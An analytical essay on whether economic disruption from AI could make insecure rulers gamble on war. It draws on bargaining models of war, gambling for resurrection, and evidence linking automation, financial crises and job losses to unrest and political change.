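# AI Economic Disruption, Insecure Governments and the Incentive to Risk War

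## The claim that a threatened government may risk a war

A leader who expects to lose power can have a reason to start or prolong a war that the country would be better off without. Political scientists have modelled and tested this idea for decades. It may also apply to governments, some of them nuclear-armed, that face an AI economic shock, meaning a fast loss of jobs, incomes, tax revenue or asset values caused by the spread of AI or by a collapse of investment in it.

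A hypothetical country depends on call centres, back-office work and software, and its government depends on taxes on the wages from that work. Over two years, AI systems take over most of the work. Unemployment triples, revenue falls by a third, and the treasury starts to pay soldiers late. The ruler took power in a coup fifteen years ago and has since jailed or exiled most rivals. The ruler now learns that several generals are meeting in private, and can expect prison or execution if their plot succeeds. A disputed province across the border has a weak garrison, and seizing it might win back the army and rally the public. The attack might also fail and cost the ruler power, but the ruler expects to lose power anyway.

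### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, and both sides know this before they fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they don't agree in advance on roughly what the war would have settled and avoid the losses. Most of the field now frames the question this way. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, this view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced, in widely used textbooks, the older view that states fight simply because victory is worth having.

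A small model shows the force of the question. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, say a stretch of territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Each side wins with probability 0.5, and each pays a cost of 0.05 whether it wins or loses. (The cost is in the same units as the prize, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if few of its soldiers die.) A's expected value from war is then

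0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.45

and B's is the same. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.45. B also wants more than 0.45, so it prefers any settlement that gives A less than 0.55. Every split in which A gets between 0.45 and 0.55 therefore beats war for both of them. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. If p is A's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost, so its width is just the two costs added together. More destructive wars leave more room for a deal.

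Changing the balance of power moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) considers a state that is certain to win. With the costs above, if A is sure of victory, the range runs from 0.95 to 1, and B can still keep a small share because conquering it would cost A something. Grievance isn't enough to cause a war either. Suppose A holds 0.7 of the territory and B holds 0.3, but B would rather fight for an expected 0.45. A would rather give up territory, down to a share somewhere in the range, than fight for 0.45 itself, so the border moves without a war.

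Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, the states don't enjoy gambling with what they have, and they can divide the prize. Fearon thought the last rarely fails on its own, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. That leaves two main reasons rational states might fail to reach a deal they both prefer to war. One is private information that each side has a reason to distort. If both believe their own chance of winning is 0.6, each holds out for at least 0.55 of the prize, and their demands total at least 1.1, more than the whole. Neither can take the other's word about its strength, because each gains by exaggerating. The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is better for both sides fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep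 it later.

### When the leader's interest parts from the state's

All of this treats a state as one person. Fearon knew that it isn't, and in a footnote he set aside wars that leaders choose because they collect the benefits while the population bears the losses. He called such mechanisms "very important empirically", but they were not his subject. Slantchev says more pointedly, also in a footnote, that a ruler may gamble on war rather than face removal. Lake and Wan now list leaders' separate incentives among the field's active lines of research.

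Suppose that, in the same two-state model, A's generals will overthrow their ruler unless A gets at least 0.7 of the prize. B will not concede that much in peace, because it does better by fighting than by conceding more than 0.55. The two states still have a bargaining range, but every settlement in it leads to the ruler's overthrow, while war offers the ruler an even chance of survival. War is worth only 0.45 to the state, less than an even split, but a ruler who cares about little except office would still prefer it.

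The figure of 0.7 is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the generals would settle for 0.52, B could grant it and still do better than by going to war, and the ruler's weakness at home would lead to hard bargaining instead of fighting. In this set-up, insecurity leads to war only when the ruler needs a bigger success than the other side would concede peacefully.

A ruler can risk a war without being reckless by temperament. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) argues that a taste for risk can come from the job. In its formal model, leaders who want to keep office are cautious when things go well and seek risk when they go badly. Fearon compared a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many leaders are like that, though he allowed that Hitler may have been.

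A leader's willingness to risk a war also depends on how they would lose office. Regular removal happens under the accepted rules, such as through an election, a term limit or a party vote. Forcible removal happens through force or the threat of it, such as in a coup, revolt or revolution. A prime minister who loses an election usually keeps a pension, a party and a reputation, all of which a disastrous war could ruin. A dictator who expects to be executed after a coup has much less to lose from such a war.

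A diversionary war is a conflict that a leader starts or escalates abroad to improve their position at home. The leader may hope that citizens will rally round the flag or blame foreigners for the lost jobs. Gambling for resurrection is a narrower idea, in which a leader chooses a risky action with a poor average result because only an unlikely success would keep them in office. The example above used even odds, but a ruler can have the same incentive at much worse odds. If A's chance of victory were one in ten, war would be worth only 0.05 to the state, but it would still give the ruler a 10 per cent chance of survival instead of none. A leader can also fight for survival by using a foreign conflict to weaken domestic rivals directly, for instance by sending a disloyal regiment to the front, which can work even if the war achieves nothing else.

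### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "gambling for resurrection" was used in banking before it was used in the study of war. In *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, Romer and Weingast (1991) applied it to American savings and loan associations, which collapsed in large numbers in the 1980s. In 1981 some 85 per cent of the roughly 3,750 federally insured institutions were losing money, and regulators allowed many insolvent ones to stay open. The owner of an insolvent lender had little or nothing to lose from a very risky investment, because the government's deposit insurance fund covered the extra loss if it failed. If it paid off, the lender might become solvent again and the owner kept the gains.

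Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, established the idea in the theory of war. In their account, a head of state usually knows far more about a foreign conflict than the voters do. Since voters can't tell whether a war was wise when it began, they judge the leader by how it turns out and remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages military adventures, but it also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to fight on, even when well-informed citizens would end the war. Evidence about leaders who prolong losing wars doesn't by itself establish that a leader at peace would start a conflict, which the scenario of the ruler and the generals requires.

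The banking parallel fits well in other respects. The ruler is in the position of a failing lender's owner, and the population, like the taxpayers, bears most of the losses. Desperate owners were only part of the explanation for the banking losses. Romer and Weingast's main argument is about Congress, which could have stopped the betting. They blame it for pressing regulators to go easy on failing lenders and for being slow to supply the money to close them. In late 1985 the chief regulator asked for an extra 14 to 15 billion dollars, and by 1989 the liabilities had reached 200 billion.

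*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019), however, found that distressed American commercial banks became more careful on average. It covered two decades that each contained a banking crisis, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and tracked banks with both thin capital and a small cushion against losses over the following year. These banks shrank their lending, cut dividends and raised new capital, and their measured risk fell. The pattern was similar in both decades, despite a large tightening of regulation in between. The sample leaves out the savings and loans, and an average can hide a few banks that gambled heavily. Still, the finding is a fair warning against assuming that people in trouble usually take a long shot just because they could gain from it. Bank managers also have reputations to protect and depositors who might run, and these pressures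 seem to have usually outweighed the temptation to gamble.

### Preventive war and accidents

A state fights a preventive war to keep a rival from growing stronger, whatever its leader's position at home. A government that attacks because it fears a rival's lead in military AI is fighting a preventive war, and it could do so even with full employment and a loyal army.

Fearon traces such wars to a commitment problem. Suppose A and B will divide the prize afresh every year, and A knows that its chance of winning a war will drop from 0.5 to 0.2 next year and stay there. From then on, B will never leave A more than 0.25 of the prize a year. A war today would give A an even chance of keeping the whole prize permanently. If A values each of at least the next three years as much as this one, even getting the whole prize this year would not make up for what it stands to lose later. B would willingly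 promise to stay generous, since it doesn't want to fight while it is weak, but A knows that nothing will hold B to the promise once B is strong.

One way to tell a preventive war from a gamble for resurrection is to ask whether a leader in no danger of losing office would have wanted the same war. In practice the answer may be unclear, because an AI economic shock could create both motives at once. A government that loses a third of its revenue may have to cut its army, so the state's power declines just as the ruler's hold on office weakens. Historians would have trouble saying whether the war was caused by fear of the state's decline or fear of losing office.

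Escalation is a step that raises the intensity, scope or risk of a conflict, from a threat or limited strike to nuclear use. Leaders often escalate on purpose, but escalation can also happen when no leader intends it, as when a patrol fires on the wrong ship or a radar crew mistakes a flock of birds for missiles. The claim about threatened governments concerns a deliberate choice, at least at the start, but one crisis can involve both kinds of escalation. Goemans and Fey, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, point out that a leader can create risk on purpose by starting a limited war that might grow into a larger one. A ruler who wants only a short, popular crisis over a border province may set off events that neither government can stop.

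### What has to be true

For an AI economic shock to lead to war by way of a ruler's fear of removal, six things have to hold together.

1. The shock threatens the leader's hold on office. Plenty of governments survive recessions, and lost jobs matter here only if they turn into lost votes, unpaid soldiers or crowds that the police won't disperse.
2. Removal would be forcible, or ruinous in some other way. An elected leader who faces prosecution after leaving office might qualify; one who faces a quiet retirement probably doesn't.
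3. Conflict improves the leader's odds of survival. The ruler in the scenario must have some real prospect of winning the province, or of using the fight against the generals, and must believe that the army would be grateful afterwards.
4. No cheaper remedy exists. Borrowing to pay the soldiers, arresting the plotters, sharing power with them or fleeing abroad with a guarantee of safety would all be less dangerous than a war.
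5. Nobody stops the leader. Ministers, a party, a parliament or the officers who would have to carry out the order might refuse, or might use the order as their excuse to act.
6. The risk of catastrophe does not deter. If the neighbour has nuclear weapons, losing may mean the destruction of the capital with the ruler's family in it, which is worse than almost anything the generals have in mind.

All six conditions must hold, which can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If, for illustration, each condition has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is 1 in 64. If each has an 80% chance, it is about one in four. These are the chances that a government decides to risk war. The chance that the decision leads to a large war is lower, because the other side may back down or the fighting may stay small.

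Those calculations can also mislead if the inputs are averages over all governments, because the conditions tend to occur together. A ruler who has jailed every rival has more reason to fear a coup than an election, and has often removed the people who could veto an attack. In such a country the second and fifth conditions may both be close to certain before any shock, while both may fail in a country with regular elections and an independent parliament.

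## How economic disruption from AI could threaten a government's hold on office

An AI economic shock could weaken a government by destroying jobs, reducing wage tax revenue, wiping out money invested in AI companies, or ending export work such as call centres and software services. Each of these hurts different people. Graduates who can't find a first job can vote and protest, and soldiers whose pay is late can help overthrow the government. By December 2026 some of the damage was measurable, though far smaller than in the hypothetical country of the ruler and the generals. Most research on automation and politics deals with elections, so the evidence on regular removal from office is much better than the evidence on coups.

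### Lost jobs and blocked careers

American employers have so far held back on hiring more than they have laid people off. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the broader economy. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

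Total US employment is still growing, though slowly. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimated a gain of 38,000 jobs in November, the latest month (*Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November*, 2026).

Young, educated people lose most from a hiring freeze. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of a generation with degrees and no way into the best-paid sectors. They can vote and protest in large numbers, but they can't easily strike because they have no jobs to walk out of. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that displaced professionals may organise better than the labourers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century. That seems more likely for people who lose their jobs together than for people who were never hired, because those who were never hired share no workplace and may not know that AI played a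 part.

Cash payments may not be enough to calm workers who fear AI will harm their jobs. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to see the system as "rigged". The pattern was strongest among those who value work for its purpose, companionship or status. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. The survey can't establish whether fears about AI cause political pessimism, since gloomy people may expect the worst of both AI and politicians.

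American voters have already opposed the AI industry at the polls. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are poor evidence of anger about jobs. They do show how a democracy can absorb such anger, since voters could block a data centre without removing anyone from office.

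### Falling tax revenue

A government can lose revenue to AI even if the economy doesn't shrink. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, so it collects

0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24

AI then moves 10 from wages to profits, and output stays the same. Revenue falls to 22.5, a loss of about 6 per cent. If the 10 goes instead to a foreign AI company that pays no tax in the country, revenue falls to 21, a loss of 12.5 per cent, not counting any spending on the unemployed. Growth could bring revenue back to 24 if wages stayed at 50 and domestic profits rose to 60, taking total output to 110.

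The tax rates are invented, and a government could change them, but it might not do so in time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that political systems respond slowly to changes in work, and that institutions may already be deeply damaged by the time lost jobs show up in tax receipts.

Spending cuts affect people whom AI never threatened, including pensioners, teachers, police officers and soldiers. Pensioners can vote against the government, and teachers can close schools by striking. Soldiers can overthrow a government quickly, so an insecure ruler has good reason to pay them first. The army would probably run short of money only after other groups had lost a great deal, so riots over pensions or food prices might come well before a coup.

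### A collapse in AI-linked assets

Shares in technology companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with such companies, dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). It fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

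A fall in share prices first hurts people with savings, who vote but seldom riot. It becomes more dangerous to a government if it brings down banks that lent to AI companies and their builders. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examines 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It compares votes and seats after recessions that involved a banking crisis to those after other recessions, for up to ten years from the start of each recession. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far-right vote share rose by about 30 per cent, for example from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. The far left did not gain as much. After the Second World War, such crises also brought smaller government majorities and more divided parliaments, which were associated with more changes of government.

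Protests also increased after financial crises. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), a summary for a wider audience, compares the five years before each crisis with the five years after. General strikes rose by at least a third, violent riots doubled and anti-government demonstrations almost tripled. Because this is a simple before-and-after comparison, other events may account for part of the rise. Most of the political effects faded within ten years.

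Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on politics, and even very deep slumps had much less effect when there was no banking crisis. The three economists suggest that citizens may excuse a slump that follows an oil shock or a war, but not one they blame on reckless lending and favouritism. Bank bail-outs make the anger worse. The study deliberately left out stock market crashes, so the autumn's losses would count among its cases only if banks began to fail.

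Voters might treat a wave of AI lay-offs as bad luck, or they might blame ministers who had subsidised the data centres. Jedlička makes a similar point about companies, arguing that who the public blames for lay-offs matters more than whether AI caused them.

### Lost export work

AI could take both jobs and foreign earnings from a country that sells office services abroad. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment has stalled or fallen since the launch of ChatGPT, while other white-collar work has kept growing.

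Few of the workers who leave benefit from that growth. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Call centres have been a way into steady office work for many women and young people.

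The Philippines is an important exception. Its call centre workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, but the country's industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025, growth of roughly 3 per cent, The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). One explanation, from the economist Emma Harrington, is that AI makes it easier to hire across borders by reducing language barriers (Fortune, 2026). An early AI translation tool on eBay raised international exports there by 17.5 per cent.

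Both trends can be real, since companies may be cutting call centre jobs in rich countries and sending part of the remaining work to Manila. The Philippine industry would then be safe as long as a cheap worker with AI is better value than AI alone. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, expects AI agents to cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 per cent, and some of that saving would presumably come out of wages in the Philippines.

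If the work disappeared, the harm would spread beyond the people who had done it. A country that earns fewer dollars has less to spend on imported fuel and food, so its currency may fall and prices may rise for everyone. Voters in India and the Philippines could punish the government at the next election, but in a country without real elections, protests in the capital might be the only way to remove the government.

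### What earlier machines did to politics

The clearest evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from English farms. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. The machines spread quickly after 1810. The Captain Swing riots began in August 1830 and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

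In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used old newspapers and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one. This doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because farmers may have considered their labourers' mood when deciding where to buy them. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow in England's heavy clay, so clay soil limited the use of machines for a reason unrelated to labourers' mood. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more restless before the machines spread.

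The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per machine, against about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size, because the average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots. At 6.4 riots each, those machines would account for about 0.4 riots per parish, more than actually happened. The estimate is probably this high because the records miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had a newspaper advertisement that mentioned one, so each recorded machine probably represents several.

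Labourers rioted less where they could leave for other work. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, and it was stronger where enclosure had taken away the common land on which poor families kept animals. These comparisons are more tentative than the main result, but they matter for AI because, if it replaces office workers in many industries at once, those workers may have nowhere similar to find work. The riots didn't overthrow the government, however. The army put them down, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and political reform followed.

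Industrial robots have affected politics less visibly, through voting. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs a similar person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to reduce the chance that local conditions were influencing both robot adoption and votes.

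Bocconi University, where the study's three researchers work, reported that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to back the radical right than voters at the 25th. That gap is large relative to those parties' average support in the sample, which was only about 5 per cent, but a shift of that size would seldom bring down a government by itself. The data covered 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. More exposed voters were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) reported that Stanig suspects the decline of trade unions helps to explain why angry voters turned to the right.

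Many of these voters blame trade and immigration, rather than automation, for their insecurity. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found this pattern among workers. A leader whose voters already blame foreigners for lost jobs may find it easier to win support for a quarrel abroad.

### Economic crises and the fall of autocrats

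Studies of voters can't show what would happen to a ruler who doesn't depend on votes. Funke and colleagues left the dictatorships of Germany, Italy and Portugal out of their results on elections. They cite Chwieroth and Walter (2013), who studied banking crises in 20 developed and developing countries since 1830. Chwieroth and Walter found that governments are more likely to lose power after a crisis now than they were in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, perhaps because citizens have come to expect the state to manage the economy. Their finding counts election defeats as losses of power, so it is only loosely relevant to coups.

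*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives a version of the familiar argument that autocrats are especially vulnerable to slumps: a regime that bases its legitimacy on economic growth, and not on elections, is in danger when growth fails. Suharto's fall in Indonesia in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, fits this argument. But North Korea's rulers survived a famine in the 1990s, and Robert Mugabe survived hyperinflation in Zimbabwe a decade later. These cases are too few to show how much a slump raises an autocrat's risk of losing power.

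Suppose a ruler collects 100 in revenue, keeps 40 for the palace and pays 60 to the army. A slump then cuts revenue to 70. If the palace still takes 40, the army's share halves to 30, and a general who promised to take only 20 could offer the troops 50. The ruler could make the same offer and survive. In this example, a slump leads to a coup only if the ruler refuses to share the loss or the soldiers don't trust the ruler's promise. Rulers who have broken many promises may therefore be vulnerable to a coup.

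This suggests that falling tax revenue and lost export earnings are the most likely causes of forcible removal, since both cut the money that keeps armed men loyal. Blocked careers and falling share prices threaten an autocrat less directly. They can lead to mass protests, whose outcome depends on whether officers will order their men to shoot. AI might also change this dependence on officers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), automated armies could make coups more likely, because a small group could seize the systems that control them, though AI could also make non-democratic regimes more stable.

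### The case that AI will steady governments

Voters tend to reward governments for a good economy, which AI may bring. Antoniades and colleagues tested this using the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. They measured how strongly employers in each county were competing for workers with AI skills, and used the sudden release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to separate the effect of AI from older local trends. An increase of one standard deviation in that demand raised the vote for the Democrats, who then held the White House, by 3.4 percentage points. Moderates accounted for most of the swing, and also reported lower unemployment and a better opinion of the economy. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas, where the party had the most votes to gain.

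Some of this came from people moving. AI jobs attract graduates, who already lean Democratic, so their arrival changes a county's vote even if no one switches parties. The Democrats also lost the presidency in 2024 despite this advantage. Still, the study measures real votes during real AI adoption, which makes it better evidence than surveys that ask people to imagine losing their jobs.

In Western Europe, workers in occupations that AI affects heavily often expect it to raise their pay. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that they lean towards the mainstream right and away from redistribution and the populist right, which would reassure most governments. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* reports the opposite, a positive link between exposure to AI and support for the radical right across 26 European countries. The two studies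 cover different sets of countries, and the second measures exposure by matching patents to job tasks. Neither study proves that exposure to AI causes these political leanings. For now, the direction of AI's effect on European voters remains unclear.

The gains from AI could also fund help for the people it harms. According to Colantone, import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that adopt robots tend to prosper and can in principle finance help for those who lose out. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, to spend the proceeds of AI on new jobs in care, education and public services. This would address Jacobs's worry about cash, because it would replace lost work with other work. Jedlička thinks the European Union's welfare systems and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy may each soften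 the shock.

Much of the case for stability therefore depends on who gets the money. Threshing machines made English farming more productive, but labourers rioted because they lost their winter wages while the profits went to landowners. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that job losses from AI could also lead to a violent backlash, and argues that countries should judge the technology by the benefits that remain after subtracting such harms. An elected government has to spread the gains widely enough to win a majority, while a ruler who fears only the army can stay safe by sharing much less. Governments whose countries lose export work may have no gains to spread, because the companies that profit are based abroad and pay their taxes there.

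## Why a leader about to lose office may prefer a risky conflict

Leaders usually keep office by doing well enough. A leader who expects to fall short has little reason to care by how much, since either a modest defeat or a crushing one would remove them from office. Such a leader may take risks that the country would refuse. Researchers have used several formal models to work out when this temptation leads to war and when the other side can prevent it.

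### Judging leaders by results

Downs and Rocke argue that leaders are tempted by risky conflicts because citizens know less than the leader and so judge a war by its result. Judging this way sometimes removes an "innocent" leader, one who made the best possible decision in a hard case. Citizens can't easily make an exception for bad luck, because every reckless leader would claim to have been unlucky.

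Suppose a war is going badly. Ending it now would cost the country 20, and citizens would remove any leader who accepted that loss. Fighting on offers a one in ten chance of recovering everything and a nine in ten chance of losing 50. The expected loss from fighting on is

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45

so a well-informed citizen would stop the war. The leader has no chance of keeping office by stopping and a one in ten chance by going on. Citizens can remove a leader only once, so a threat that might have deterred the leader from starting the war does nothing to keep a loss of 20 from becoming a loss of 50.

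This problem would go away if citizens knew what the leader knew, because they could then keep a leader who sensibly cut the country's losses. But Goemans and Fey show that a leader can want to gamble even when nobody is hiding information.

### A gamble with nothing hidden

In Goemans and Fey's model, a dispute can end anywhere from 0, the worst outcome for the leader's country, to 1, the best. The leader depends on a selectorate, meaning the people whose support decides who rules, such as voters in a democracy or officers in a military regime. Each of its n members supports the leader with probability s(x), which rises with the outcome x. The leader stays if more than half of them do, and cares about nothing else. The leader's chance of survival is roughly

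u(x) = Φ[√n(s(x) − 1/2)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here converts the leader's distance from majority support into a probability. At exactly half support, the chance is 50 per cent. With 200 members and s(x) = x, it changes quickly on either side of that point.

| Outcome x | Leader's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% |
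| 0.8 | almost 100% |

On a graph these figures form an S, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A leader whose country is heading for 0.4 has an 8 per cent chance of survival. If the leader can replace that result with an even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6, the country's average outcome is still 0.4, but the leader's chance of survival rises to about 46 per cent. This is because 0.6 almost guarantees survival, while 0.2 takes away a chance that was already small.

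A leader heading for 0.6 has the opposite incentive. A gamble with equal chances of 0.4 and 0.8 would cut the chance of survival from 92 per cent to about 54 per cent, because 0.8 would add almost nothing to the leader's security and 0.4 would remove most of it.

Goemans and Fey also work out the best gamble for a leader who can choose any spread of outcomes with a given average. For the leader at 0.4, this is a 65 per cent chance of reaching about 0.61 and a 35 per cent chance of total defeat, which gives a 62 per cent chance of survival. An outcome of 0.61 is enough to satisfy the selectorate, so the leader doesn't aim for total victory. The leader loses almost nothing by risking total defeat and, because the average is fixed, accepting that risk makes the good result more likely.

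War is also destructive, so a realistic gamble would lower the country's average outcome, but the leader might still take it. Suppose the leader must either accept an outcome of 0.4 or fight a war with a one in ten chance of 0.6 and otherwise total defeat. War lowers the country's average outcome from 0.4 to 0.06 but raises the leader's chance of staying in office from about 8 to 9 per cent.

The selectorate would be better off if it could promise to spare leaders who start from a weak position. But once a bad result arrives, its members have no reason to keep that promise, and the leader knows it. Goemans and Fey therefore trace the gamble to a commitment problem between a leader and the leader's own supporters. In the preventive wars that Fearon described, the commitment problem is between two states.

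Their formula also understates how steeply the leader's chance of survival rises with support, and therefore understates the case for gambling. It treats the number of supporters as about twice as variable as it would be if 200 people decided independently. If they do decide independently, and each has a 0.4 probability of supporting the leader, an exact calculation puts the leader's chance of survival at only about 0.2 per cent. An even gamble between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 raises that chance to about 50 per cent.

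### When the other side buys off the gamble

If B knows that A's ruler is about to gamble, B can offer enough to make the gamble unnecessary. Goemans and Fey's main theorem states when B will do so. In their model, B's leader can make an offer, and A's ruler can either accept it or gamble. Each member of B's selectorate supports B's leader with a probability equal to B's share of the prize. For members of A's selectorate, the probability is α times A's share, so the higher α is, the more likely they are to support their ruler for a given share.

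Suppose A's ruler is likely to fall at the outcome both sides expect. If the selectorates are large enough, the theorem gives two results:

- If α is above 1, B makes an offer that A's ruler accepts.
- If α is below 1, B offers too little and A's ruler gambles.

B's leader needs about half the prize to stay in office, and A's ruler needs about 0.5/α of it. A settlement can keep both in power when α is above 1, because their needs add up to less than the whole prize. When α is below 1, any offer large enough to save A's ruler would probably bring down B's leader.

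To see how large the difference can be in the model, suppose each country has a selectorate of 200 and both sides expect A to end up with 0.3 of the prize.

| | α = 1.25 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that gives A's ruler even odds of survival | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Smallest share A's ruler will accept instead of gambling | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| B's leader's chance of survival after conceding that share | 90% | 9% |
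| B's leader's chance of survival if A gambles | 73% | 61% |

If B's leader has supporters who are easy to please, B offers A's ruler a better deal and there is no war. A leader of B with demanding supporters prefers to risk A gambling on war. Goemans and Fey use this result to explain why Britain offered no acceptable terms before Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917.

B's politics therefore matter as much as A's. If B's leader is secure, B can give up some territory to a desperate ruler in A, but it may not be able to if its leader is also in trouble. An AI economic shock that hit both countries could make both leaders need a larger share at the same time.

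The theorem is less informative when B's leader is in danger and A's ruler is safe. In that case B's leader gambles on war, and A can't offer concessions to prevent it because the model lets only B make offers. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold when both sides can make offers, but they don't prove it.

### How the value of office narrows the bargaining range

For some leaders, staying in office doesn't depend on reaching a sharp threshold, and each gain improves their chances a little. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued that leaders make concessions more readily when the result of a dispute has little effect on their tenure and when losing office is not very painful. They tested their theory with data on leaders' fates.

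A simple linear utility function captures the argument. In peace, a leader whose country gets a share x of the prize receives

U = x + (a + bx)V

and in war the leader also pays a cost c. The terms are:

- x, the value of the share itself;
- a, the leader's chance of keeping office if the country gets nothing;
- b, the amount by which that chance rises if the country gets everything;
- V, how much better it is to keep office than to lose it, including any prison sentence avoided.

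If the country wins a war with probability p and the winner takes everything, war is worth p + (a + bp)V − c to the leader. Setting this equal to the value of peace gives the smallest share the leader will accept:

x = p − c/(1 + bV)

In the opening example, p was 0.5 and each side's cost was 0.05, so the bargaining range ran from 0.45 to 0.55. Now suppose b is 0.5 and V is 6 for both leaders, so office is worth six times the whole prize. Each slice of territory then matters four times as much to the leaders, because it also helps them stay in office, while the cost of war is unchanged. Dividing each cost by 4 shrinks the range to between 0.4875 and 0.5125.

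The narrower range still contains peaceful deals, so it doesn't cause a war by itself, but it leaves less room for error. If each side thinks its chance of victory is 0.53, each will normally accept 0.48 of the prize, which leaves enough for both. With the leaders' careers at stake, each holds out for 0.5175. Their demands then add up to more than the whole prize, so slight optimism that was harmless before can prevent a settlement.

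The result does not depend on a, so a leader who is unpopular for reasons that no foreign success could change bargains just like a secure one. In this version, an AI economic shock makes a leader harder to satisfy only if it makes the leader's survival depend more on what happens abroad, or makes losing office worse. In the S-shaped model, a loss of support can itself make the leader harder to satisfy, by pushing them from the safe end of the curve towards the dangerous middle.

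A leader may also benefit from the fighting itself, whatever its result. *Bargaining and Leaders*, a short teaching guide from Game Theory 101, treats this benefit as a reduction in the cost of war. If A's leader gains g from any war, A will accept nothing below 0.45 + g, while B still won't concede more than 0.55. No peaceful settlement satisfies both once g exceeds 0.10, the sum of the two sides' war costs.

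Researchers associate this condition with Ahmer Tarar's 2006 work. *When Conflict is a Political Strategy* (Liporace, 2021) credits Tarar with proving that diversionary motives can make the bargaining range disappear. If g is only 0.06, a range still exists, but it runs only from 0.51 to 0.55.

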